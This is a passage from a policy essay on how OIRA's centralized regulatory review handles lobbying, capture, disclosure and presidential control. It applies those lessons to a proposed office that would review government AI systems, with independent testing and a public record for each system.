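Opponents of central review wrote the study. One of them, Rena Steinzor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Centralized Review Politicizes Protection of Public Health, Worker Safety, and the Environment* that OIRA is a "one-way ratchet" that weakens protections for industry's benefit. The attendance figures come from OIRA's own records and do not depend on her view. Her claim that the changes weaken rules needs more support, because OIRA's labels, like Croley's data, show only whether a rule changed.

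Stuart Shapiro, an OIRA analyst from 1998 to 2003, replied to the study in an essay posted by the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness. He said nobody could name a public interest group that OIRA had turned away, and recalled Sally Katzen saying publicly that she used to beg such groups to request meetings. In his view, a group that can afford to file comments can afford a meeting. The Center for Progressive Reform answers that groups with small budgets have to choose which rules to follow, and that many are based far from Washington. Telephone meetings have since made distance less of a problem, but they haven't eased the budget constraints. Some groups also lack experience, and in 2023 several told OIRA that they "don't quite know how to do this effectively," according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Plans Ways to Improve Public Meetings on Regulations* (2023).

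Businesses dominate meetings at the European Commission as well as at OIRA. Companies and trade associations accounted for 69 percent of meetings with Commissioners' offices in 2025, and nongovernmental organizations for 16 percent (The Good Lobby, 2026). This seems to happen wherever access depends on having the staff to request it.

The balance between businesses and nonprofit groups shifts when the government's agenda changes. Brookings found that in President Trump's first year, nonprofits held 1.2 meetings with OIRA for every one that businesses held on rules that repealed or delayed regulation. Nonprofits came to these meetings because they now had more to lose. Businesses still held the majority of meetings overall.

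### Comparing the text before and after

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined whether lobbying was associated with larger changes to rules. They studied 1,526 final rules that OMB reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011 and found that outside groups had lobbied on 126 of them during the final review.

For the lobbied rules, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency sent to OMB with the version it later published. The software ignored small differences in punctuation, formatting and order. It scored each rule from 0 percent, for identical texts, to 100 percent, for completely different ones. The median score was 11 percent and the highest was 86 percent. Haeder and Yackee also read the changes and rated their importance, and the analysis using those ratings gave similar results.

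Groups do not choose which rules to lobby on at random, so the study used a selection model, a two-stage statistical method. The first stage estimated how likely each rule was to attract lobbying, given its economic significance, the agency that wrote it and other features. EPA rules and economically significant rules were much more likely than most to attract it. The second stage estimated which factors were associated with larger changes in the 119 lobbied rules with complete data, correcting for how likely each rule was to be lobbied. It therefore compares heavily lobbied rules with lightly lobbied ones, and does not show how lobbied rules differed from those that attracted no lobbying.

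Each additional group that lobbied went with about 0.6 percentage points more change. The study also counted the meetings at which only industry groups, or only public interest groups, were present:

| Who attended | Meetings in the sample | Extra change per meeting | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only industry groups | About 194 | 2.3 points | 0.6 to 4.0 points |
| Only public interest groups | About 28 | 5.0 points | −1.4 to 11.4 points |

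The meeting totals and intervals are calculated from the study's averages and standard errors. The result for industry is statistically significant and the result for public interest groups is not, although the estimated effect for public interest groups is larger. That estimate rests on only 28 meetings, so the true effect could be zero or several times the effect for industry. Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* treats the difference in significance as a sign of "inherent antiregulatory bias." The study gives decent evidence that rules change more when industry lobbies more, but it does not show that OIRA ignores everyone else.

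An industry-only meeting does not mean that nobody opposed the industry, since an environmental group might have had its own meeting the next day. Haeder and Yackee tested directly whether rules changed more when all the lobbying came from one type of group, and found no significant effect.

An earlier study by Steven Balla, Jennifer Deets and Forrest Maltzman (2011) found little evidence that lobbying OIRA generally changes rules. It relied on OIRA's own labels, which show whether a rule changed but not how much. The two findings are compatible because lobbying could affect the size of the changes without affecting whether a rule changes at all.

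Haeder and Yackee later extended their work to earlier stages of review. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* reports nearly 800 meetings on 315 rules. Industry groups and law and lobbying firms made up almost two-thirds of attendance. An Education Department rule on career training programs drew 43 groups. The article also reports that OIRA was more likely to change rules from liberal agencies such as EPA than from moderate or conservative ones, under both Bush and Obama.

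### Why lobbied rules might change anyway

Haeder and Yackee describe a Food and Drug Administration rule on asthma inhalers. A group asked OMB to delay the rule's effective date for one widely used drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year. The request may have caused the delay, but officials may also have decided on their own that patients needed longer to switch, or another agency may have said so.

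All of this research has the same difficulty. An expensive or badly drafted rule is likely to worry companies, other agencies and OIRA's economists all at once. It will then have more meetings and more changes, even if the meetings achieve nothing. Haeder and Yackee controlled for a rule's economic significance, its length and its time under review, among other things. They could not control for every objection inside the government, and they write that the association "may or may not be causal."

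EPA's rules change more often than other agencies' rules, and EPA accounted for 41 percent of the meetings. If it also accounted for 41 percent of the rules with meetings, and meetings had no effect, about 73 percent of the rules with meetings would still have changed, compared with about 66 percent of the rest. That would account for about a third of the 29 percent difference that the Center for Progressive Reform found. Other features of controversial rules could account for some of the remainder.

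Lobbying can also change a rule because the lobbyist is right. Sunstein (2013), in *OIRA and the Public*, says that meetings are "generally not a big deal or decisive," but that one can help if it draws attention to a provision that needs work. He recalls industry meetings that had no effect, where the whole message was that a rule was bad and OIRA should return it. Conrad also thinks most meetings achieve nothing visible, with exceptions such as those about narrow technical points or rules that stretch an agency's legal authority. Both men have an interest in describing the meetings as harmless, though a lobbyist also has a reason to tell clients that meetings work.

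GAO's 2003 report found that in seven of 11 rules, at least some of OMB's recommendations resembled those of outside parties, but GAO did not conclude that the outside parties had caused them. Cattaneo (2022), in *Influenced or Influencer*, reviews the research and finds little evidence of improper influence. That is a fair reading of the studies, but they are not well suited to detecting such influence because they rarely establish who first asked for a change. The evidence for unequal access is strong and some influence seems likely, but nobody has shown that outside groups have captured OIRA.

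### Can central review protect against capture?

Livermore and Revesz (2013) argue in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* that, contrary to the usual criticism, OIRA can protect the public from captured agencies. An industry that deals with one agency for decades has good reason to invest in relationships there. The same investment is worth less at OIRA, which reviews rules on every subject and may not deal with that industry again for a year. OIRA also consults other agencies, whose officials have different interests, and cost-benefit analysis requires it to consider people who never asked for a meeting. Presidents have usually appointed OIRA administrators with few ties to particular industries.

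The argument is strongest when an industry wants a narrow favor. If a trade association persuades its regulator to keep out foreign competitors, OIRA's economists will probably notice the cost to consumers, and the State Department may object too. The argument is weaker when many industries share an interest. Almost every regulated company would like rules that cost less to follow, so national business associations have a reason to build a lasting relationship with OIRA. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that OIRA's focus on cost-benefit analysis makes it far from neutral, because people whose losses are hard to price struggle to make their case there.

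If review mainly corrected capture, OIRA should sometimes make weak rules stronger, especially at agencies close to the industries they regulate. Liberal agencies' rules change most under presidents of both parties, which the theory would not predict unless interest groups have captured those agencies. The pattern may instead reflect the cost of their rules, as Shapiro suggests. Trump's first year would be a better test. When EPA moved to repeal limits on power plant emissions, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, met with OIRA and asked it to look again at EPA's technical assumptions. Under the theory, this is how central review should help, but the meeting does not show that the group gained anything.

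Livermore and Revesz acknowledge that OIRA's failure to review agencies' inaction is a serious weakness, because an industry that has captured its regulator may want that regulator to do nothing. They would therefore have OIRA review denied or unanswered petitions for new rules. This would limit the extra work and use the knowledge of people outside government, but it would not help anyone who lacked the means to write a petition.

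### An AI office would see the same companies again and again

The argument that a central office resists capture is weaker for AI review than for OIRA. OIRA may review a rule on catfish one week and truck brakes the next, while every case at an AI office would involve the same industry. A company that sold software to 20 agencies would need 20 approvals from one office, so it would gain a lot from a good relationship with the reviewers. Putting the office inside OIRA would not solve this if the same small team handled all the AI cases. Consulting other agencies would still help, unless most of them already used the company's product.

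Reviewers in an AI office would also depend more on companies for information than OIRA's staff do. OIRA's staff can often check a claim about costs against public data or ask another department. If a vendor tells an AI office that an error is unavoidable, the vendor may be the only one with the training data and internal tests needed to check this. For frontier models, a few developers have most of the relevant expertise, and they can offer reviewers better-paid jobs. Even an honest reviewer may trust the engineers who know most about a system, especially if no one else is explaining it.

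Benefit claimants are unlikely to counterbalance what the vendor says, because many will not know that software ranked their claims. Conrad raises a similar problem in rulemaking, where some of the people a rule would protect have no organized group to speak for them. His example is people who were sold mortgages they could not afford before the 2008 financial crisis.

Companies will sometimes want more regulation. A vendor whose product has already passed review would benefit if the office made the test harder for a competitor, and a large developer may handle strict paperwork more easily than a small one. The office should therefore be as careful with a company's warnings about a rival as with its praise for its own product.

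### Safeguards for an AI reviewer

The vendor of the fraud-ranking software might tell the office that longer delays are inevitable for claimants with limited English because their claims are harder to verify. The office would then have to decide whether to believe the vendor.

To balance the discussion, the office could invite people with different experience. For example, it could ask a legal aid organization that helps these claimants to respond to the same point. The organization might report that many of the delayed claims included translated documents, a fact the vendor had not mentioned. Unlike OIRA, the office would have to issue invitations itself, since few affected people would come forward. It would not need equal numbers on each side, because one group that can explain a complaint is more useful than ten that repeat it. Conrad's objection to favoring newcomers would not apply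 if the office added people without turning anyone away. Katzen's experience suggests, however, that many groups will decline because they lack time or money.

A funded public advocate would deal with the shortage of money. Many US states already pay a consumer advocate to represent households when utilities seek to raise rates. An AI advocate could read the vendor's confidential test results, hire an expert, and ask the office to run further tests. If the office had 50 disputed cases a year and each took three weeks, about three full-time advocates could handle them. The advocate would have to choose between claimants, though, since the software helps some and harms others. The office should not appoint the advocate or control the advocate's budget, because an advocate who depended on the office would have a reason not to criticize it.

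The Center for Progressive Reform would abolish OIRA's lobbying meetings and have the office rely on the written record. Written arguments are cheaper to submit than a visit to Washington, and others can answer them if the office publishes them. But writing would not remove the imbalance, because interest groups also dominate written comments on rules and the process favors business, according to studies that Haeder and Yackee cite. Meetings are useful for technical questions, when an engineer may need to demonstrate the system or explain a strange result. An AI office could allow meetings for that purpose and require that any argument about whether to approve the system be made in writing. Murphy (2014) argues that prompt, searchable disclosure of contacts with officials would help public interest groups respond in time, but says nothing could realistically cure the imbalance in resources.

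Conflict-of-interest rules would exclude a reviewer who recently worked for the vendor or owned its shares from the case. They should also cover outside testers and advocacy groups that take the vendor's money. A waiting period before reviewers could join a company whose product they had assessed would reduce their incentive to favor it. If the rules were too strict, the office might struggle to hire anyone with recent experience, so it would be better to exclude people from particular cases than from the job. The rules would not address a reviewer who has no financial tie but has come to share the industry's assumptions.

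Independent testing is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it lets the office check what the vendor says without choosing whom to trust. A tester could take a set of old claims that the vendor had never seen, replace poor translations with good ones, and run the software again. If the extra delays mostly disappeared, they were not inevitable, but if they remained, the vendor might have been right or the software might have another flaw. The office should choose the tester even if the vendor pays, and change the test claims regularly so that vendors cannot design their products around them. The office would still have to decide how long a delay is acceptable, and the vendor would still lobby over that.

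The developer of a frontier model controls access to it, and part of the evidence may be classified. An advocate would need a security clearance, and a legal aid organization could contribute less. Rival developers would have the expertise to challenge a company's claims but also a commercial reason to do so. Testers independent of any developer therefore matter even more, provided the government can give them enough time and access.

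The office could also measure how much its meetings affect its decisions, which researchers have not managed to do convincingly for OIRA. For a random sample of cases, it would assign two reviewers, one who met the vendor and one who saw only the documents and test results. Each would write a decision before they discussed the case. If the reviewers who met vendors were regularly more lenient, the office could investigate why. If a meeting had revealed a fact missing from the documents, the office could require that information in future submissions. If both reviewers had the same facts and only the one who met the vendor was persuaded, the office would have a good reason to limit such meetings.

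## What the public can see

Researchers have had trouble measuring influence at OIRA largely because the public record rarely identifies who asked for a change. President Clinton meant Executive Order 12866 to make review "more accessible and open to the public," and on paper it requires a fairly full record:

| When | Who discloses | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| During the review | OIRA | The status of each rule, including whether anyone has asked the President or Vice President to settle a dispute, and who asked |
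| During the review | OIRA | A note of each written comment from outsiders, and the date, subject and participants of each meeting or call with them |
| After the agency issues the rule | The agency | The analysis it gave OIRA, the substantive changes made since it submitted the draft, and the changes OIRA suggested |
| After the agency issues the rule or announces that it will not | OIRA | All documents it exchanged with the agency during the review |

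Outsiders can follow the lobbying during a review, but they learn what OIRA told the agency only after the decision. If an agency withdraws a draft and announces nothing, arguably neither the agency nor OIRA has to release anything.

OIRA has become more open about its contacts with outsiders, which it began posting online in 2001. In 2016 it announced that it would ask everyone at a meeting for their name, organization and client, and would post the answers with any briefing papers. OIRA's *Regulatory Review Disclosure* page also links to a list of pending rules, updated daily, and to statistics going back to 1981. The Biden White House (2023) drafted guidance on publishing the meeting data in a machine-readable format, but the next administration reversed the order it was based on. Disclosure of what officials say to one another has improved much less.

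### GAO's 2009 follow-up

Six years after its study of 85 rules, GAO examined 16 more issued between January 2006 and May 2008. OIRA had reviewed 12 of them, and 10 of those had changed during the review. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had planned to make dietary supplement producers keep reserve samples for three years but reduced the period to two.

Every agency had some documentation, an improvement on 2003. But of the eight rules with documented substantive changes, only four had public files that identified the source of the changes. In at least three of the other four, the changes affected the binding text of the rule. FDA's file on dietary supplements contained 62 marked-up documents. A reader who went through them could find the edits but not who had asked for them.

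Agencies also disagreed about which changes were substantive enough to disclose. One office counted only changes to the regulatory text, which would exclude a rewritten estimate of a rule's benefits. The files were also hard to find. When GAO's staff searched the government's central website for rulemaking documents, they found all four of the Transportation Department's rules but only one of EPA's four and one of FDA's four. An OIRA official told them the office does not check rule by rule whether agencies meet their disclosure duties.

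Twelve rules from three agencies are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole government, but the problems were basic and easy to fix. GAO asked OMB to define "substantive" and to have agencies state in each final rule whether review had changed it, label their files in a standard way, and clearly identify OIRA's suggestions. OMB replied that the ideas had merit but did not act on them, so GAO closed all four recommendations as not implemented. According to GAO, by 2014 OMB had adopted only one of GAO's 12 recommendations on the openness of OIRA's reviews, the one about identifying the people at meetings. Agencies often failed to explain even why a rule needed review. GAO testified in 2016 that for 72 percent of 109 rules it had examined, agencies did not explain why the rule was considered significant.

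### Missing letters and phone calls

The Center for Effective Government's *Disclosure at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* looked for gaps in OIRA's record of outside contacts. The study covered rules from EPA, the workplace safety agency OSHA and the highway safety agency between October 2001 and January 2013. For these agencies, OIRA had disclosed 647 meetings but only 28 written comments and nine phone calls. In about six months, it held 43 meetings on coal ash, the waste from coal-fired power plants, but listed no letters or calls on the subject.

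The center finds it hard to believe that nobody at those 43 meetings brought talking points or sent an email afterward. Some of the missing letters may have an innocent explanation, since when visitors hand over documents at a meeting, OIRA posts them with the record of that meeting. OIRA may also have turned callers away, because only the administrator or a chosen deputy may take calls on the substance of a rule. But nine calls in more than 11 years is very few for rules that attracted so many meetings. The study gives good reason to doubt that the log is complete, although it does not identify any call or letter that OIRA failed to disclose.

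### Changes made before the review begins

The largest gap in the public record comes from informal review, which happens before an agency formally submits its draft. Suppose EPA's staff want to limit a pollutant to 50 parts per billion, and OIRA persuades them by telephone to choose 60. EPA then submits a draft with a limit of 60, OIRA clears it, and EPA publishes it. Anyone who compared the submitted draft with the published rule would find no change.

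*OMB Violates Presidents Executive Order on Transparency in Rulemaking*, a 2012 letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how OIRA defended this gap. The office took "review" to mean only formal review, which GAO had found could last a single day after weeks or months of informal talks. It also took "all documents" to mean only those exchanged by its branch chiefs and their superiors, although desk officers handled most exchanges. John Graham, then OIRA's administrator, argued in 2003 that neither the order nor any statute required more.

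The order's wording partly supports him. It requires agencies to compare the published rule with "the draft submitted to OIRA for review," a phrase that excludes earlier drafts. But another clause requires them to identify changes made at OIRA's suggestion and sets no starting date. The limit to branch chiefs is harder to defend, since the order does not mention rank. According to the Center for Effective Government, some agency officials told Curtis Copeland, who studied delays for ACUS, that their leaders refused to take part in informal reviews because of the secrecy.

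POGO's own example is a rule on financial conflicts of interest among researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The proposal, published in May 2010, required research institutions to post the conflicts on a public website. The final rule, published in August 2011, let them instead give the information in writing to anyone who requested it. POGO had heard from someone outside the government that OIRA was attacking the website requirement. That is weak evidence that OIRA caused the change, and the institutions could have persuaded NIH to make it through ordinary public comments. POGO asked NIH and OMB for documents that might settle the question, but had received none five months later.

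Officials sometimes keep unresolved disputes secret too. Lisa Heinzerling, the former EPA official, told ProPublica that she once drafted a public notice that a disagreement with OIRA was going up the chain of command. She thought the order required the notice, but OIRA told her "in no uncertain terms" not to release it.

### The case for confidentiality, and Mendelson's reply

Officials probably give franker advice when they can criticize a draft, or suggest an idea and then drop it, without seeing their words in the press. Presidents also claim a constitutional privilege to keep their advisers' advice confidential. In *Sierra Club v. Costle*, the court allowed private White House meetings on a pending rule, reasoning that a president and his staff must be "briefed fully and frequently about rules in the making."

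In recommendations from 1980 and 1988, ACUS tried to protect candor without hiding evidence. It advised that agencies should generally be free to receive policy guidance from the White House without putting it in the public file. But they should promptly publish any important factual information the White House gives them, and eventually any official written guidance from the head of the reviewing office. This distinction is sensible because outsiders may be able to correct factual errors. In practice, though, an official who questions a study's findings is often giving factual information and policy guidance at the same time.

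John Morrall, OIRA's deputy administrator until 2008, told ProPublica that opponents could use the information "against the president." This defense is less persuasive, because voters cannot hold a president accountable if they never learn anything that might embarrass him.

The legal scholar Nina Mendelson (2010), in *Disclosing 'Political' Oversight of Agency Decision Making*, similarly argues that across the whole system of White House review, agencies rarely mention what the White House wanted, so voters cannot reward or punish the President for it. This weakens the argument by supporters of review that it makes rules more legitimate because voters elect the President. By "political" reasons, Mendelson means reasons that come from the President and his senior appointees, whatever their content. They can be proper, such as a judgment about how much to spend on reducing a risk when the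 statute leaves that open, or improper, such as pressure to ignore a scientific finding. Outsiders cannot tell which kind prevailed unless someone discloses the reason.

A rule on formaldehyde in wood products illustrates her point. EPA sent it to OIRA in May 2012 with estimated benefits of $91 million to $278 million, mostly from treating fewer children for asthma. During the review, asthma disappeared from the priced benefits, cutting the total by more than 80 percent. According to ProPublica, the only explanation in the edited version was that EPA "later concluded" it had too little information to put a price on the effect. An economist may have found a weakness in the estimate, or someone may have wanted the rule to look less worthwhile. The public could see the edit but could not find out why it was made.

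Mendelson would require agencies to summarize the substance of White House influence in each significant rule. A summary would protect candor better than releasing every email, because it could give the White House's position and reasons without revealing who argued for what. She suggests a fuel economy rule from March 2009 as a possible model. But the agency would write the summary, and an agency head who works for the President has little reason to make it revealing. Still, some openness is clearly possible, since President Obama publicly took responsibility for stopping the 2011 ozone standard.

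### Why courts rarely fill the gap

Executive Order 12866 does not let anyone sue over a missing document. People can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but it exempts many that reveal internal deliberations. Davidson and Leib, in *Regleprudence*, place OIRA in an area of administrative law that is "mostly immune from judicial review." A company or advocacy group can still challenge the rule itself, but the court then examines the reasons the agency chose to publish.

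Agencies have a legal motive to leave politics out of the reasons they publish for a rule. Michael Herz, who reviewed Mendelson's article for Jotwell, thinks two Supreme Court decisions suggest that an agency cannot justify a rule just by saying the White House wanted it. In a later case, four or perhaps five justices implied that it might be able to. Because the law is uncertain, an agency that changes a rule at the White House's request is better off finding a technical justification and publishing only that.

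Some scholars, including Kathryn Watts, think judges should accept certain political reasons so that agencies could admit them. Mendelson doubts that this would lead to much more disclosure, because fear of losing in court is only one reason agencies stay silent. It would also leave judges to separate good political reasons from bad ones. She would rather require disclosure directly, have judges enforce that requirement, and let Congress and the public debate which reasons are acceptable.

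### What an AI office could publish, and when

An AI reviewer would have more legitimate secrets than OIRA, so it would need to decide in advance what to publish and when.

The office could publish basic facts about a system as soon as the agency submits it, such as the vendor, the system's purpose, the number of people it affects and the deadline for a decision. It should disclose meetings with the vendor within days, and publish error rates for each group along with the decision. Error rates show how the government treats the public, and the agency can make their release a condition of the contract even if the vendor calls them trade secrets.

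Other information needs protection only temporarily. Reviewers should be able to exchange drafts privately until they decide, but the office could release the drafts 30 days later, even if the agency has withdrawn the system. The old claims used to test the fraud-ranking software should stay secret while they are in use, so that the vendor cannot tune its product to them. After that, the office could let independent researchers study them with the claimants' identities removed. The office could also describe a security flaw once the vendor has fixed it.

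Only overseers with the right clearance should see unfixed security flaws, source code and details of classified uses. The same limit should apply to outsiders who want to see the exact signals that make the fraud software flag a claim, because a dishonest claimant could learn to avoid them. The office can still tell the public what kinds of data the software uses. For each item it withholds, the office should publish the type of information, the reason for withholding it, who approved the secrecy and when that approval expires. Vendors will be tempted to mark everything confidential, so they should have to justify each item. An inspector general or GAO could then check whether the secrecy is justified.

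Most test material for a frontier model would need the same protection. But the government could publish the dates of the review, the general type of risk examined and whether it asked for changes, without revealing any hacking tests. Even these details would help outsiders judge a process whose basic framework the government has not published.

### A minimum record for each system

Every reviewed system should have one public record, in a standard searchable format and linked to the agency's AI inventory. For the fraud-ranking software, it might look like this:

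| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question put to the office | May the agency use version 4 to choose which of its two million yearly claims investigators open? |
| Tests relied on | An independent tester ran past claims. The software found 12,000 fraudulent claims, and staff found 8,000. It delayed 3 percent of claims from honest people with limited English and about 1.2 percent of other honest claims. |
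| Changes required | The vendor removed the claimant's preferred language from the data, at the Justice Department's request. This barely affected the delays. |
| Dissent | The agency objected to the condition below because it would need more investigators. |
| Conditions | Staff choose which claims to open when the claimant has limited English, until a new version meets the limit on unequal delays. |
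| Information withheld | The signals that raise a claim's score. The inspector general has seen them. |
| Next review | In 12 months, or sooner if an update changes more than 5 percent of the results. |

The record should attribute requests and dissents to institutions and leave out the names of junior staff. Readers could then see, for example, that the Justice Department wanted a change and why, while its analysts could still argue freely among themselves.

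The record should begin when the agency first contacts the office, to avoid OIRA's problem with informal review. The agency would save the current version of the system and its test results at that point, and the office would later publish the differences between that version and the one it approved. Some agencies might put off asking for advice as a result, but agencies would have less to gain from settling everything in private before submitting the system.

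OIRA and the agencies could neglect their disclosure duties because doing so did not affect the rule. An AI office could make its approval take effect only when the record is public, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The agency would then want the record finished as soon as possible. The agency might still write a vague record, so an inspector general should compare a sample of the records with the underlying messages and publish any important omissions.

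## Who the reviewer answers to, and who works there

A complete public record would show what a reviewer did, but it would not stop anyone from pressuring the reviewer. OIRA can get a cabinet department to rewrite a rule because its requests carry the President's authority. For the same reason, the President's advisers can get OIRA to hold a rule until after an election, as they reportedly did in 2012. An office further from the White House would be harder to pressure, but agencies could ignore it more easily.

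### The democratic case for presidential control

Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, defended presidential control of agencies as a law professor, shortly after working on domestic policy in the Clinton White House. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001) starts from the problem that Congress leaves many choices to unelected agency officials. Kagan argues that under presidential control voters can tell whom to blame, because the president is the most visible person in government. He also has a national constituency, and because he wants to be reelected and later to leave a legacy, he has a reason to consider the general public and not just the groups that follow one agency.

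Kagan admits that an election rarely reveals what voters think about a particular rule. But she argues that without the President, the main influences on an agency are its permanent staff, interest groups and a few congressional committees, all of which have weaker ties to a national majority than the President does.

She attaches two conditions. The first is that presidents use their influence openly, because hidden influence leaves them freer to favor narrow interests. The second is that they respect scientific findings, since she sees "no good reason for a President to displace or ignore purely scientific determinations." She does want presidents to have a strong role in deciding how much risk to accept when the science is uncertain. By her reasoning, a president could decide how many wrongly delayed benefit claims are acceptable, but should not override a scientific finding about how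 many a piece of software delays.

Like Mendelson, Heinzerling objects that secrecy undercuts the accountability Kagan describes. Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) adds that only the agency has an institutional commitment to the statute it administers, while White House staff care about costs and benefits or the President's agenda. Kagan's answer to that worry is that courts can strike down an unlawful action even if the President ordered it. This answer is reasonable for rules, but courts rarely review the AI systems that agencies use.

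### Bagley and Revesz's reply

Bagley and Revesz (2006), in *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, reply that "OIRA is not the President." The White House can follow only the most prominent rules, so OIRA's officials handle the rest with little supervision. Few voters will hear of those reviews, let alone hold a president responsible for them. The president also appoints the heads of most agencies, who can carry out his wishes as well as OIRA can. This is consistent with Acs and Cameron's finding that appointments, not review, probably explain the drop in smaller rules under George W. Bush.

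Being close to the President also doesn't protect a reviewer from interest groups. In 1989, Congress refused to renew OIRA's funding or confirm a new administrator, and a White House council led by Vice President Dan Quayle took over much of the oversight. The council weakened or stopped rules on matters including aircraft noise, wetlands, pollution from city incinerators and access to housing for disabled people, and tried to leave "no fingerprints." While campaigning, Quayle held closed meetings with business people who had donated to his party, and the council's director often attended. Bagley and Revesz don't claim that OIRA was captured in the same way, but the episode undermines the idea that a president's national constituency is enough to keep interest groups from swaying his reviewers.

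Bagley and Revesz also criticize the design of review. OIRA examines new rules closely, repeals less closely and inaction hardly at all, which makes sense only if agencies tend to regulate too much. According to one theory, they do so because officials want bigger budgets. Bagley and Revesz offer the federal highway safety agency as a counterexample. In the late 1970s, its staff passed 900 and its inflation-adjusted budget peaked while it was shifting from safety standards to vehicle recalls. Only 8 percent of the price increases that its safety rules caused between 1967 and 1986 came in the second half of that period. One agency cannot disprove the theory, but its record shows that an agency may regulate less as it grows.

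Kagan points out that Clinton used presidential control to push agencies into action, so control does not have to favor deregulation. However, Clinton did this largely through public orders to agency heads, and his version of OIRA review still began only when an agency proposed something. An AI reviewer could be biased in either direction. An office set up to speed adoption might treat every safeguard as an obstacle, while one set up after a scandal might see every new system as a threat. The law should therefore require the reviewer to consider the harm from keeping a bad process as well as the harm from adopting a bad system.

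### Political use of the office

OIRA has become more openly political in recent years. A White House (2025) press release used OIRA's yearly figures to credit the administration with the "Best Deregulation Year in History." As described earlier, those figures overstate the deregulation, and OIRA both compiled them and reviews the rules they count. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, OIRA's October 2025 memorandum encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal arguments instead of analyses of the repeals' effects.

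Legal Planet's *The Decline and Fall of the "Regulatory Czar"* (2026) argues that OIRA has become a "minor outpost" of OMB because the administration has nearly stopped weighing benefits. "Minor outpost" probably goes too far, since OIRA still reviews hundreds of drafts a year and has gained authority over independent agencies. But an office can have less room for its own analysis even as its formal power grows.

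Senate confirmation has been a limited safeguard. President George W. Bush made Susan Dudley administrator in 2007 through a recess appointment, which required no Senate vote. Jeffrey Clark issued the 2025 memorandum as acting administrator.

### OIRA's staff and caseload

Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) gives staff numbers for every fiscal year since the office opened:

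| Fiscal year | Staff |
|---|---|
| 1981 | 90 |
| 1989 | 60 |
| 1999 | 47 |
| 2004 | 56 |
| 2015 | 43 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 58 |

The early figures count allotted positions, and those from 1991 count full-time equivalents, so they aren't fully comparable. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget* puts the 1981 staff at 75, while a speaker on the Federalist Society's *Deep Dive Episode 230* remembers about 100. OIRA has fewer staff now than it did at the start by any of these counts.

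OIRA's caseload has fallen even faster than its staff. Under Reagan, it reviewed more than 2,000 drafts a year, or about 25 for each of roughly 80 employees. In 2024 it did 554 reviews, according to Ballotpedia, or fewer than ten per employee. But many of the staff work on statistics, privacy or information policy. In January 2025, a directory listed 62 people, about 21 of them in the three branches that cover subjects such as the environment, health and transportation. If those branches did all the rule reviews, each person had about 26 a year. OIRA's desk officers also check the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and can have more than 1,000 under review at once.

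The Congressional Research Service counts OIRA's staff by branch, not by profession, so the balance of economists, lawyers and scientists is uncertain. OIRA has had economists from the beginning, when it took in staff from the Council on Wage and Price Stability along with statisticians and regulatory specialists. No branch specializes in testing software, and the only one with "science" in its name, which had about 11 people in 2025, also handles statistics.

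In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) studied more than 22,000 OIRA reviews and found that staffing mattered as well as politics. Reviews took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked, and the lack of capacity made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most. A president who wants quick approvals therefore has a reason to pay for more reviewers.

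Caseload does not fully explain how long reviews take. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) notes that reviews were shorter from 1991 to 1993 than they are now, although OIRA had far more rules to review. Many of those were minor rules that OIRA no longer reviews, so the average case is probably harder today.

AI reviews would take more work per case, because someone has to run tests. Suppose each of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories needed six weeks of one tester's time, and a tester worked 46 weeks a year. Reviewing them all in one year would take 58 testers, as many people as OIRA employs in total. Reviewing them over three years would take about 19, not counting the work for new systems and updates.

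Hiring them would not immediately give the office much influence. Rudalevige's *Beyond Structure and Process* (2018) attributes OIRA's effectiveness less to Reagan's order than to the decade of experiments before it and to continued investment in its staff, leverage and reputation. A new AI office would have no such history, and agencies would learn from its first few cases whether they had to take it seriously.

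### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress's standard way to protect an agency from the White House was to put a board in charge and let the President dismiss members only for causes such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that many similar agencies relied on.

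*Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it. The commission uses that power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI board would lack. Kagan joined the dissent. Her 2001 article had defended presidential control but accepted that Congress could shield some agencies from it.

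If Congress created a board that could hold back a company's frontier model, a president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. A president has an even stronger claim to control a board that reviews only agencies' own AI, because it would give orders to his own departments. That case is slightly different, however, because the Court's definition of executive power refers to carrying out a law against private parties. Members of a purely advisory board might have a better chance of keeping their protection from dismissal, though the Court left little of the old precedent in place.

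Congress can still require Senate approval of members, a quorum for any decision, or a supermajority vote that needs support from both parties. Whether these would restrain a president depends on what happens when the board cannot act. If systems could go ahead without its approval, a president could disable review by dismissing members. If high-impact systems had to wait for a decision, dismissing members would delay the administration's own projects, which would give the president a reason to keep the board working.

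The Court did not decide whether a president can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom a department head appoints. For now, Congress may be able to protect a chief tester from removal more strongly than the head of the agency. The Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling could also affect civil service protections, so Congress may later be less able to do this.

### The federal AI testing center and the White House

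The Commerce Department's AI testing center faces the same tension between influence and independence. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and was formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has a role in the government's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models.

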